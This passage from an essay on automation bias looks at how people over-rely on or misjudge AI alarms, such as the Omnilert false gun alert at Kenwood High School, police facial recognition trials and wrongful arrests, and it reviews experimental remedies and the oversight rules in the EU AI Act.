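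The students in the luggage task did almost the opposite, and stopped using the green cues as soon as the red ones became doubtful. But the students had seen the aid make mistakes, while the models judged each piece of code with no record of the tool's past errors. The models' results look more like those of the mammogram readers who overlooked cancers their software had not marked. Liu and Gao tested only isolated pieces of code in two programming languages, with notes they had partly invented. Their results are a reason to test language models that screen other kinds of alarm, but not evidence about human guards.

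### What makes each response more likely

Operators tend to double-check or reject alarms after frequent false ones, and to defer to them after long periods without a visible error. According to the survey of explainable-AI studies, overloaded people either accept the advice to save effort or stop using the system because it adds to their work, and researchers do not yet know why their responses differ. The survey also reports that people rely on AI more when they have more variables to consider, and when it is unclear whether a case is serious or harmless. When the answer looks obvious, they may not read the prediction.

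Expert operators can compare an alarm's label with their own judgement, so they are more likely to follow only the alarms they agree with. This helps if their judgement is good. Radiologists, for example, can learn from biopsies how often they are right. But given Marchment and Gill's findings on malicious intent, an operator who overrules a "suspicious behaviour" alarm because of her experience may be replacing one poor guess with another.

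*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and *Computer Says No* both cite evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, because people examine a decision more thoroughly if they expect to defend it. But accountability can also increase the bias when following the machine is easier to defend, as it was for the doctors who felt legally obliged to follow up every marked aneurysm.

How easily an operator can check an alarm can matter more than any of these attitudes. A supervisor who can see the track by turning her head does not need to decide whether to trust a "person on track" alarm. She can look again at the man by the barrier just as easily, but doing so may only confirm what she already thought of him.

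## How an alarm gains force as it passes to other people

The supervisor can look again at the man by the barrier, but a patrol officer on another platform knows only what his colleagues tell him. His opinion of the man therefore depends on how much of their uncertainty they pass on.

Suppose the supervisor thinks the man is probably waiting for somebody, but asks for a second opinion because she has a queue to deal with. The message could change like this:

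| Stage | Information available | Message passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A score of 0.71, with a threshold of 0.70 | "Suspicious behaviour", with three still images |
| Supervisor | The label, the images and her own doubts | "The system's flagged a man by the barrier. Can someone take a look?" |
| Control room | Her request | "Suspicious male at the ticket barrier" |

Although nobody in this chain has lied, the patrol officer doesn't learn that the score was barely above the threshold, that the supervisor thought the man harmless, or that the alarm came from a computer. He may also assume that two colleagues have judged the man suspicious, when they have only repeated a label, which adds no evidence.

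People can pass on an alarm without believing it. Suppose a supervisor asks an officer to check the person flagged whenever she thinks the chance of trouble is above 1%. If the officer assumes that she calls only about likely offenders, he will think she considers trouble far more likely than she does. Each may also leave the judgment to the other, because she expects him to assess the person when he arrives and he thinks she has already done so.

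Passing an alarm on can also weaken it. If the officer knows that the supervisor forwards every alert, he may be slow to respond even when she has recognised a wanted robber.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps and waiting for a lift with teammates outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand.

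Omnilert's monitoring staff saw the image first. Griffin (2025) quotes a company spokesman as saying that it "closely resembled a gun being held", so the staff "verified" it and forwarded it to the school system for assessment. "Verified" seems to have meant that the image was worth sending on, but someone who received the alert later could easily take it to mean that a person had confirmed a gun.

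The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. According to The Baltimore Banner, fifteen people received it, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Within two minutes, three officials had reviewed and cancelled it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) identifies them as the system's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the police department.

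The principal, Kate Smith, had received the alert as a text message. She followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated the incident, found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text canceling the alert. Smith may have missed that text and not known that others had already dismissed the alert. She also tried to contact the safety staff.

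At 7:17 Smith reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". By Allen's account, about eight police cars came, and officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. Smith noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

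The school system stresses that Omnilert's alerts concern "objects, not individuals". The software had found an object with some features of a firearm. Nineteen minutes later, people were treating the object as a weapon, and an officer was looking for the student as a suspicious person. Police later said that officers had acted "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be true, since they could not have known from such a report that a computer had raised the alarm or that three people had rejected it.

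### Why the cancellation didn't stop the alarm

The trained reviewers at Kenwood looked at the evidence, disagreed with the machine's label and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Communication failed afterwards, at least as much as anyone's judgement did.

A facilitator from the police department had helped cancel the alert, yet officers from the same department arrived 17 minutes later. The cancellation had gone out through Omnilert's notifications, while the alarm had been passed to a resource officer and then to a precinct. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police become involved. Anyone who receives an alarm can pass it on by any means, so a cancellation has to reach all of the recipients, including those its sender doesn't know about.

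It is less clear whether Smith deferred to the machine. She may have seen a gun in the enlarged image, or she may have been unable to rule one out. She had failed to reach the safety staff, so she had a reasonable case for reporting a possible gun to a police officer, who could check further. But eleven minutes had passed since the cancellation, which was enough time for someone to walk outside and look.

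It was also unclear what Smith was supposed to do. Two days after the incident, Griffin reported that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Six days later, the school system stated that administrators like her received alerts only "for awareness purposes" and should contact its safety officials with any concerns. A principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman "for awareness" may well feel obliged to act. The school system said it had trained principals in person, but it had no attendance records, so the inspector general could not verify the claim.

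The inspector general's figures also show that an alert was unlikely to need police even after a person at Omnilert had checked it. Matthews reports that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the remaining alerts required the schools to notify police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would therefore reach the schools, and fewer than four would need police. If the filter discarded no real threats, an alert that passed it was 25 times as likely to need police as an unchecked one, but the chance was still below 1%. Someone who assumes there's probably a gun because a person checked the alert is right to give the check some weight, but gives it far too much.

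Charles County, another Maryland district with Omnilert, sends its alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs the team, told Griffin he can usually send principals a picture of the student and ask who it is. The principal then gets a question from someone who has already assessed the threat. Stoddard also said his district had had no false positives, but he mentioned contacting parents about toy weapons, so he may count a toy gun as a correct alert.

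### Competing accounts of the picture

Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. He said the object looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, whom police had shown the image, said it "looked like a bag of chips."

The inspector general put more weight on the position and movement of Allen's hand. Allen was holding an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. This is compatible with the company's account, since the inspector general also found that reflections contributed.

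Omnilert declined to release the image on privacy grounds, so outsiders can't judge it. The people who have described it publicly already knew what the object was. Allen had just eaten from the bag, and the company had a product to defend. The decisions people made that evening are better evidence of how the image looked. Omnilert's staff saw a likely gun and the school system's reviewers saw none, which suggests the image was ambiguous. The reviewers also had a short video, which may have made the object easier to recognise.

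### What the finding of no bias rested on

Allen is black, and his family suspected that his race played a part. The inspector general had also received complaints that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. His report concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" in this case. According to The Baltimore Banner, this was because the software considers neither race nor gender and focuses solely on a moving object.

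This shows that race was not an explicit input, but not that the program makes mistakes equally often for everyone. The Google service was also labelling an object when it mistook a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand for a gun, and skin colour still affected the result. To test for such a difference at Kenwood, investigators could compare false alerts per hour of footage for students with lighter and darker skin, or change the skin colour in a video and run the program on it again. Neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR mentions such a test in its account of the investigation.

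Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Examining the software could not answer that question, because even if the program makes equal numbers of mistakes about everyone, people may pass on its alerts about some students more readily than others. The student is affected by both the program's mistakes and people's decisions to pass them on.

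### The lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. Their account goes further than the official findings, and no court has yet ruled on it.

*Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, summarises the complaint. The complaint alleges that Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot to the police. If so, at least one person after Smith had a picture to judge. But a screenshot doesn't update, so anyone who opened it at 7:17 would have seen the alert as it stood before the cancellation.

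The complaint also alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, though the software had flagged one object in one student's hand. If that is true, suspicion spread from the object to the student holding it and then to his friends.

The students cite the inspector general to allege that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this overstates the inspector general's finding, since some of the alerts that didn't require police showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

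*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the students' complaint, which accuses school officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". A written procedure did exist, and safety staff cancelled this alert under it, but it evidently did not bind everyone who received an alert. The students want damages and an order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

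Omnilert says its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. The school system and the police also defend the initial handling of the alert but acknowledge problems with the cancellation. The company can point to the people who were supposed to check its alert, and the police can point to the report they received. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, Eberhart (2026) treats the case as a test of whether such a company is liable for a false alarm.

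### From the van to the street

Researchers rarely get to watch an alarm pass from one person to another, but they did in two evaluations during early British police trials of live facial recognition. They sat with operators in surveillance vans for over 50 hours in London and 35 hours in South Wales. Fussey, Davies and Innes drew on both evaluations in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*.

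When the software raised an alert, the operators, usually two, compared the passer-by's face with the photograph on the watchlist. If they found the match credible, they asked officers on the street to stop the person and check their identity. The table shows how many matches remained after each stage in London in 2018 and 2019.

| Place | Alerts | Judged credible by operators | Proved correct by an identity check |
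|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford (two days) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho (two days) | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Romford (two days) | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 9 |

(The totals come from adding up the study's figures for each day. Its text gives 26 credible alerts out of 42.)

Only a third of the matches that operators found credible proved correct. Some of the other 18 may have been right, because nobody could check the identity of anyone who disappeared into the crowd. Nobody checked the people in the 16 rejected matches either. If every unconfirmed match was wrong, the operators caught 16 of 34 false alerts and let 18 through. Their review was useful, but street officers who acted on the matches they approved still had poor odds of stopping the right person.

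Unlike the face-matching experiments, the trials had no comparison group that saw the same faces without an alert, so they can't show how much the software influenced the operators. Briefings may have encouraged operators to defer to it. One London officer described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

Operators in South Wales rejected a far larger share of alerts than those in London. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where many of the watchlist photographs were poor, they judged 78 of 2,632 alerts credible, or 3%. At the later events they accepted 80 of 268, or 30%, against 63% in London. One operator came to trust the system less after his van had no correct alerts all day, though colleagues elsewhere in the city were using the same system to make arrests. The Welsh figures don't show how many of the accepted matches were correct.

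### What the street officers didn't hear

When London operators disagreed about a match, they always chose to intervene. Under such a rule, adding a second reviewer makes wrongful stops more likely. If two operators would each accept 30% of false alerts, and they judged independently, at least one of them would accept a false alert 51% of the time. The pair would also miss fewer wanted people than one operator would. But the officers on the street would receive the same request whether both operators were convinced or one had argued against it.

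Operators who shared the software's score did not necessarily convey how uncertain the alarm was. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the scores and concentrate on the faces, but operators often read the scores aloud and remarked on the high ones. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. If people mention a score mainly when it is high, their colleagues will seldom hear one that gives them reason to doubt the label.

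Information about the wanted person could also influence how operators compared the faces. Some considered the type of offence, which has no bearing on whether two faces match. In Stratford, after a day without alerts, the software matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. A flurry of activity followed, and officers searched a busy shopping centre for her before discovering that she was the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that boredom may make a rare alert more persuasive because it offers relief from watching the screen.

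Sometimes operators had too little time to notice their own doubts. In December 2018, an officer in Soho tried to radio for someone to stop a passer-by, but his radio and tablet failed. He leaned out of the van to try again, then set off on foot after the passer-by, who had already crossed most of Leicester Square. A calmer comparison showed that the wanted man had moles on his face, the passer-by had none, and their eyes were different colours.

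Officers on the street never received some other details because the camera had not captured them. One alert showed a clear face at the bottom edge of the picture but no clothes, so the operators could describe only the person's ethnicity and hair colour, which would fit many people in central London. In Cardiff, the picture cut off a suspect's bicycle. Officers couldn't understand how he had vanished so quickly, and not knowing about the bicycle made them less likely to stop him.

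The software has improved much since these trials. At the Metropolitan Police's false-alert rate for 2025, an operator who accepted every match would nearly always be right. She would also have little practice at rejecting matches, and the officers she called would have good reason to believe her. Officers on the street would then trust the rare false match more than they trusted most correct ones in 2019.

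### Arrests after a face match

Police also use facial recognition after a crime by comparing a picture of the offender with stored photographs. The result can pass through several agencies before anyone meets the suspect.

Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. A facial recognition program had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, and prosecutors there had charged her. She spent 163 days in custody, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, until a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

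Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she had never been to North Dakota. Vagle argues that an ordinary investigation would have revealed this before the arrest. The case looks more like a failure to search for contrary evidence than a decision to discount it, since Vagle doesn't claim that the police had her proof and disregarded it. It is unclear how much the police checked.

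The police in West Fargo admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a "partner agency" that had used AI tools. The software's maker says police must corroborate its results independently, but an agency that receives a name from a partner may assume the partner has already done so. By the time officers arrested Lipps, the match had led to criminal charges in another state, so they had little reason to reconsider whether two photographs looked alike.

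Vagle cites a 2025 article by the news site Futurism about another case, in which New York police arrested a man after a facial recognition search although he bore almost no resemblance to the actual perpetrator. The police apparently had evidence that the match was wrong, since the program needs a picture of the perpetrator and they could compare it with the man himself. Vagle also cites a 2026 Washington Post report about a woman who spent six months in jail after police used a match to charge her despite contrary evidence.

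A facial recognition match can seem to gain independent support as a case proceeds. Suppose detectives put the matched man's photograph in a line-up and the witness picks him. The program selected him because he looks like the offender, so even a witness with a good memory could mistake him for the offender. The case file now contains two identifications, but the second only confirms the resemblance that produced the first.

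Clearing a suspect does not necessarily reverse the process. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man whom officers in Jacksonville wrongly arrested after a faulty use of facial recognition. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order temporarily separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report survived, so the correction, like the cancellation at Kenwood, did not reach every place the accusation had.

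These cases came to light because the people accused could prove their innocence. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, counts at least three cases, made public within a year, of people jailed for months after a false match. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed correct matches and how many wrongly accused people had no alibi.

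Police can also decide in advance which evidence counts. Laperruque quotes a training slide from the Chicago police: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." Officers who follow this advice can treat a match as a lead against a suspect but should not count a failure to match in the suspect's favour. He also quotes Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, who said that officials at the US immigration agency ICE had described an apparent match by its face-scanning app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and had said that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If ICE has such a policy, its officers may discount good evidence because they are following instructions, whatever they think of the app.

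### Stops for a driving pattern

Officers in the United States have stopped drivers because of labels they could not check at the roadside, whereas an officer with a face match can at least compare the two faces. According to Laperruque, Associated Press journalists revealed in 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using AI to analyse records from number plate readers. The system labels some vehicles "suspicious" based on where they have travelled and flags them for a stop.

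In September 2025, an officer who claimed to be from the FBI pulled over a woman on a multistate road trip and told her that a system had flagged her driving pattern as suspicious. The ACLU, which published her account, lists other stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin that were based on driving patterns.

The pattern might be an unusual route or a quick return journey, which the officer cannot see by looking at a parked car. The officer can question the driver, but her answers are hard to interpret. She may be nervous because she is hiding something, or because she is alone on a motorway with an armed stranger who has called her suspicious. A search that finds nothing shows only that she is carrying nothing illegal that day, so the officer may still not conclude that the label was wrong.

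Laperruque opposes these programmes, and his examples are stops that drivers or journalists objected to. A stop that uncovered a smuggler would be less likely to appear in his article. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the label is useful without knowing how many vehicles were flagged and what the searches found.

People who act on a program's recommendations may not know what those recommendations are based on. Laperruque describes the testimony of an ICE officer whose team chose where to carry out a raid with the help of a program that estimates how likely people are to be at an address. The officer did not know what evidence the program's recommendations came from.

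Courts may know even less. Laperruque writes that the stops he describes involved "parallel construction", in which police conceal what prompted a stop by giving a different reason for it. The real reasons emerged only through drivers' questions and court proceedings. When a judge hears that an officer stopped a car for a minor traffic offence, nothing in the case suggests that a program was involved, so the judge has no reason to ask about its error rate.

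### The strike on a school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 Newsweek article, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

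Outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI are different failures, though both could have occurred. An analyst who carefully checks a target against an old photograph may agree with the software because both depend on the same obsolete information. An analyst who relies too much on the software might instead leave a recent photograph unopened. Until investigators publish who saw which evidence and what warnings reached them, nobody can say whether people at Minab deferred to a machine.

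## What helps operators judge an alarm for themselves

A remedy for automation bias has to address the reason an operator goes wrong. Requiring supervisors to open the camera feed may help those who never checked it, but it will do less for those who discounted or misread what it showed. Most experiments on remedies count wrong answers without recording why operators gave them, so readers often have to infer why a remedy worked or failed.

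### A second person, an order and a lesson

Skitka's team tested several remedies together in a later version of the flight task, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The researchers told a third of the crews (counting a student working alone as a crew) that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. They told another third that they must check. The last third got the same order and a lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with each instruction. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions.

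| What the crews learned | False instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people make these errors | 2.59 |

Only the lesson made a significant difference, cutting obedience to false instructions by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Pairs did no better than students on their own, and the on-screen prompt had no significant effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

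The evidence for the lesson is weaker than it looks. Skitka reports that the lesson worked better than both the order to check and the ordinary training. But each group had only 32 crews, and their scores varied widely, so the 0.72 gap between the lesson and the order could easily be chance. The order may also have helped a little, but the figures are consistent with anything from a slight rise in obedience to a fall of more than a third.

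A conference abstract about the project says the lesson reduced omission errors instead. This is probably a mistake, because the NASA report and the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), both say the lesson reduced commission errors and left omission errors unchanged.

That pattern makes sense because a false instruction appears on the screen, where it can remind a student of the lesson. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the student, who has to keep checking the gauges anyway. Similarly, a station supervisor who has had the lesson might open the camera feed when her iPad sounds, but be no more likely to look at the monitors when it is silent.

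In *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), Mosier's team gave professional airline crews similar training and prompts in a simulator, and neither had any effect. The crews still made both kinds of error and remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there. Their performance depended mostly on how important each event was and how well they had done on a control flight. Perhaps they were already deciding for themselves what to check, so a general warning added little. No pilots flew alone in the simulator study, so the results from students are better evidence on whether a second person helps.

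### Accountability and practice with failures

In another experiment with the flight task, Skitka's team told some of 181 students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who didn't have to justify anything. Accountability may have reduced om
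ission errors when the lesson did not because it applied to the whole session, including the times when the aid was silent.

Mosier and colleagues tried the same idea with the pilots who faced the false engine fire. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a post hoc analysis. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a manager could not make pilots check more by telling them they will have to answer for their mistakes. Airline pilots also know they are responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter can't add much to their sense of accountability.

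Romeo and Conti report that, in one study, people choosing job candidates with a program's help checked its recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make errors, but not after the researchers stressed their responsibility for the decision. This suggests that managers could tell operators that an alarm can be wrong.

Operators can also learn about an aid's errors by experiencing some in training. In one of the 2008 space-capsule studies, the researchers told some participants that the aid could fail and let others experience wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had experienced failures later opened more of the readings they needed, though they still didn't check everything. This kind of training addresses the failure to check, but it might do little for operators like the 11 students in Manzey's later experiment who opened every necessary reading and still ordered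 the wrong repair.

The same training can leave people too sceptical, like people who see an AI's weaknesses first. A trainer who wants school guards to check gun alerts therefore has to choose examples carefully. If the guards practise only on false alarms, such as bags of crisps and umbrellas, they may learn to expect a false alarm. That expectation will usually be right, but it does not prepare them for a real gun.

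Knowledge of the subject also protects people. It is the most plausible defence against assimilation, because a person who knows what a harmless object looks like has something other than the label to judge by. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with an AI's help. Those who had trained in wound care, or who were better at diagnosis to begin with, were less likely to agree with false recommendations. In another study, giving non-experts some knowledge of the field made them rely less on wrong predictions.

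A school could train guards this way by showing them old alerts along with what the object turned out to be. It is much harder to train a station supervisor to judge "suspicious behaviour", because nobody finds out what most of the flagged people intended, and she would learn to agree with her trainer instead.

### What a wrong aid costs

Designers can also change what appears on the screen. Sarter and Schroeder studied how pilots handled icing with and without an aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for almost opposite responses, and the wrong response can make the aircraft stall (lose lift). Pilots stalled in 30% of encounters without an aid, 18% when the aid was correct, and 89% when it was wrong.

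A wrong aid therefore increased stalls about five times as much as a correct one reduced them. At those rates, the aid would have to be right at least 83% of the time to reduce stalls overall, so even an aid that is right 80% of the time would cause extra stalls.

Some pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, and others had a command display, which told them how to respond. Wrong information did more harm on the command display, perhaps because people who know only the recommended action have less to compare with what they see and feel. If the same holds for gun alerts, "object in hand, north entrance" would be better than "call police". But McGuirl and Sarter did not find the same advantage for status displays in a follow-up study, so designers should not count on it.

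The follow-up study did find that pilots benefited from seeing the aid's confidence in each diagnosis. All 30 instructor pilots had an aid and knew its overall reliability, but only half also saw these confidence levels, updated during the flight. Those pilots stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

An aid's overall reliability doesn't help an operator tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time has the same reason to follow it every time. If the aid shows low confidence during a particular landing approach, she has a reason to trust the feel of the aircraft instead. Confidence values therefore help operators who have noticed contrary evidence but would otherwise discount it.

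But the values have to be accurate. If the software at Kenwood did assign a 90% probability to a gun, as the students allege, that number would have made the guards' judgement worse. A high score can also make colleagues more likely to favour a stop, as it did in the London vans. Feedback meant to bring people's trust into line with the aid's reliability did not help in a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft, which Romeo and Conti review.

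### Graded alarms and plainer words

A confidence value can be simplified into a few grades, such as "possible" and "likely". The table shows what a school would gain from this, using the invented gun detector from earlier. It sorts the detector's alarms by score for a million scenes containing 100 guns.

| Score | Guns | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 75 | 500 | 13% |
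| Between the high and middle thresholds | 20 | 9,499 | 0.21% |
| Between the middle and low thresholds | 4 | 39,996 | 0.01% |

A detector with a single alarm at the middle threshold shows the guard the same word, "weapon", for alarms in the top two rows, although those in the first row are about 60 times as likely to be correct. If she knew the grade, she could start with the 575 alarms in the first row, which include 75 of the 95 guns. Checking them at two minutes each would take about 19 hours. Checking the alarms in the second row, which include the other 20 guns, would take over 300 hours. The school might have someone check those too, but it could reserve a lockdown for the top grade.

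In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested graded alarms, which used colour or spoken wording to show how likely an event was. People did a steering task while judging whether a set of numbers indicated an event. The grades helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload.

People may stop checking the lower grade. A guard who finds nothing in several hundred "possible" alarms in a row has good reason to expect nothing in the next, yet one gun in five is in that group. A grade is also only as informative as the score behind it, which for "suspicious behaviour" reflects annotators' opinions rather than the chance of an offence.

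Neutral wording might reduce assimilation, because a guard who reads "dark object in hand" is not prompted to look for a barrel and a grip. It also gives her a description she can check. This benefit is inferred from experiments with labels, not all of which suggest a large effect. In the face-matching study by Howard and colleagues, removing the label would have changed only a few answers in a hundred. A guard at a school that bought the software to find guns will also know that "dark object in hand" means a possible gun.

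The example of the word "Verify" suggests that adding more messages is less promising. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 because drivers were not paying enough attention while its Autosteer system was on. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Within months, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. The driver in the first fatal American crash with Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

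Too many warnings can also hide the important one. In 2009, ice disturbed the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The pilots received so many alerts, including a correct stall warning, that they struggled to work out what was happening.

### Explanations

Many researchers have hoped that operators would catch more errors if a program gave reasons for its output. An explanation could in principle address all three failures. It could show a guard which pixels set off the alarm, give her a basis for weighing the alarm against her own view, or reveal that the software had mistaken a reflection for a gun barrel.

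In a study that Romeo and Conti review, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which areas influenced the program. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the program was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

Other studies in the review found that complicated explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones left them more susceptible to wrong advice. Offering explanations in several formats did not significantly help people detect errors. In the study of first impressions, explanations made people more confident in themselves but did not reduce the bias.

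An explanation helps an operator catch a mistake only if it contains something she can check for herself. "Flagged because of posture and location" gives the supervisor at the ticket barrier nothing to check, since the man does have that posture and is in that location. "Flagged because he has been here for six minutes" at least shows her that the software has measured only how long he has waited, so she may decide that the wait is too short to be suspicious.

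### Judging before the label appears

Operators could also form their own opinion before they see the machine's. This should work against assimilation, because a label they haven't seen can't influence how they first see a picture. It also forces them to look at the evidence and leaves a record of what they thought.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whose experiment Romeo and Conti describe, compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Some participants made a decision first and could change it after seeing the advice. Others had to ask for the advice or wait for it. Two other groups got the advice immediately, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. All these groups performed about equally well when the AI was right, but the people who had to decide first, ask or wait followed wrong advice significantly less often than the others.

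Participants trusted and preferred the systems that gave explanations, and found the others more demanding. But they tended to perform worse with the systems they rated highly, so a company that chooses its software by staff preference may well choose a version that staff perform worse with.

Deciding first can also reduce accuracy. In the study of medical diagnosis discussed earlier, doctors were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's advice first. Those who judged first sometimes clung to their own opinion when the AI disagreed, and could become complacent about the AI later when it agreed. The best order therefore depends on how accurate the machine is. If it is right far more often than the operator, shielding her first opinion from its influence mostly preserves her mistakes.

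A wrong label can still sway people who have already made their own judgement, and that judgement helps them resist it only if they have some grounds for it. In the 2025 face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants judged each pair before they saw the system's answer, yet its mistakes misled many of them, and they also kept too many of their own wrong answers. In the aircraft-recognition study published in 2026, participants also answered first, and wrong advice swayed the West Point cadets less than the public, perhaps partly because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft.

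Romeo and Conti report that people who had longer to look at a problem before seeing the AI's advice trusted their own judgement more, and that extra time afterwards helped people move away from the AI's answer. A method that requires operators to form a considered opinion first will suit a radiologist better than an officer who has a few seconds before a passer-by is gone.

Hiding the label from somebody who watches cameras is also difficult, because the alarm is the reason she is looking. The software could show her the picture without the label, but if it only ever interrupts her for guns, she will know from the interruption what to look for. To prevent this, the system would have to send her some pictures it had not flagged. Adding one for every alarm would double the number of pictures she has to judge. With the invented detector, this would add 336 hours of looking for every million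 scenes, with almost no chance of finding a gun.

In return for the time spent reviewing unflagged pictures, the school would learn how often its guards see a gun in an ordinary image when they have no label to guide them. To save time, it could hide the label from only one of two reviewers, or use the mix of flagged and unflagged pictures as a test for a few hours a month.

### Patriot and Aegis

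Organisations decide how much time operators have, what they practise and what happens if they do nothing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, compare two air defence systems to show how much these decisions can matter. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Both can identify a target automatically, recommend an attack for a person to approve, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes.

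The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, since crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said Patriot training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Crews also knew the system had been considered a success in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two misidentifications of coalition aircraft led to three deaths. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in the mode that requires a person's approval, and someone approved the attack on a misidentified target.

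The order requiring human approval for each attack therefore did not protect anyone on those occasions. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic. A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

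Several qualified Navy sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning, and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to the contact to check. This helps with several kinds of failure because it gives the crew new evidence instead of another opinion about the same radar signal. But the manual also told sailors to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct response. Sailors who distrusted the equipment still needed a default, and this one could also lead them to kill the wrong people.

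The USS Vincennes also carried Aegis, and its crew's shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 shows the limits of the Navy's approach. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. The crew's mistake looks like assimilation, except that the expectation came from people and the system's data contradicted it.

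The comparison shows that two organisations with similar machines can give the person in charge very different jobs. It can't show which policy is safer, because it rests on a few disasters, with no count of the attacks that either service rightly made or avoided. The missions also differ, and a policy that leaves time for several sailors to deliberate might be fatal to a Patriot crew under missile attack.

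### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. A system must reach its users in a form that enables overseers to remain aware that they may over-rely on its output, a tendency the act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely, according to the European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 14*.

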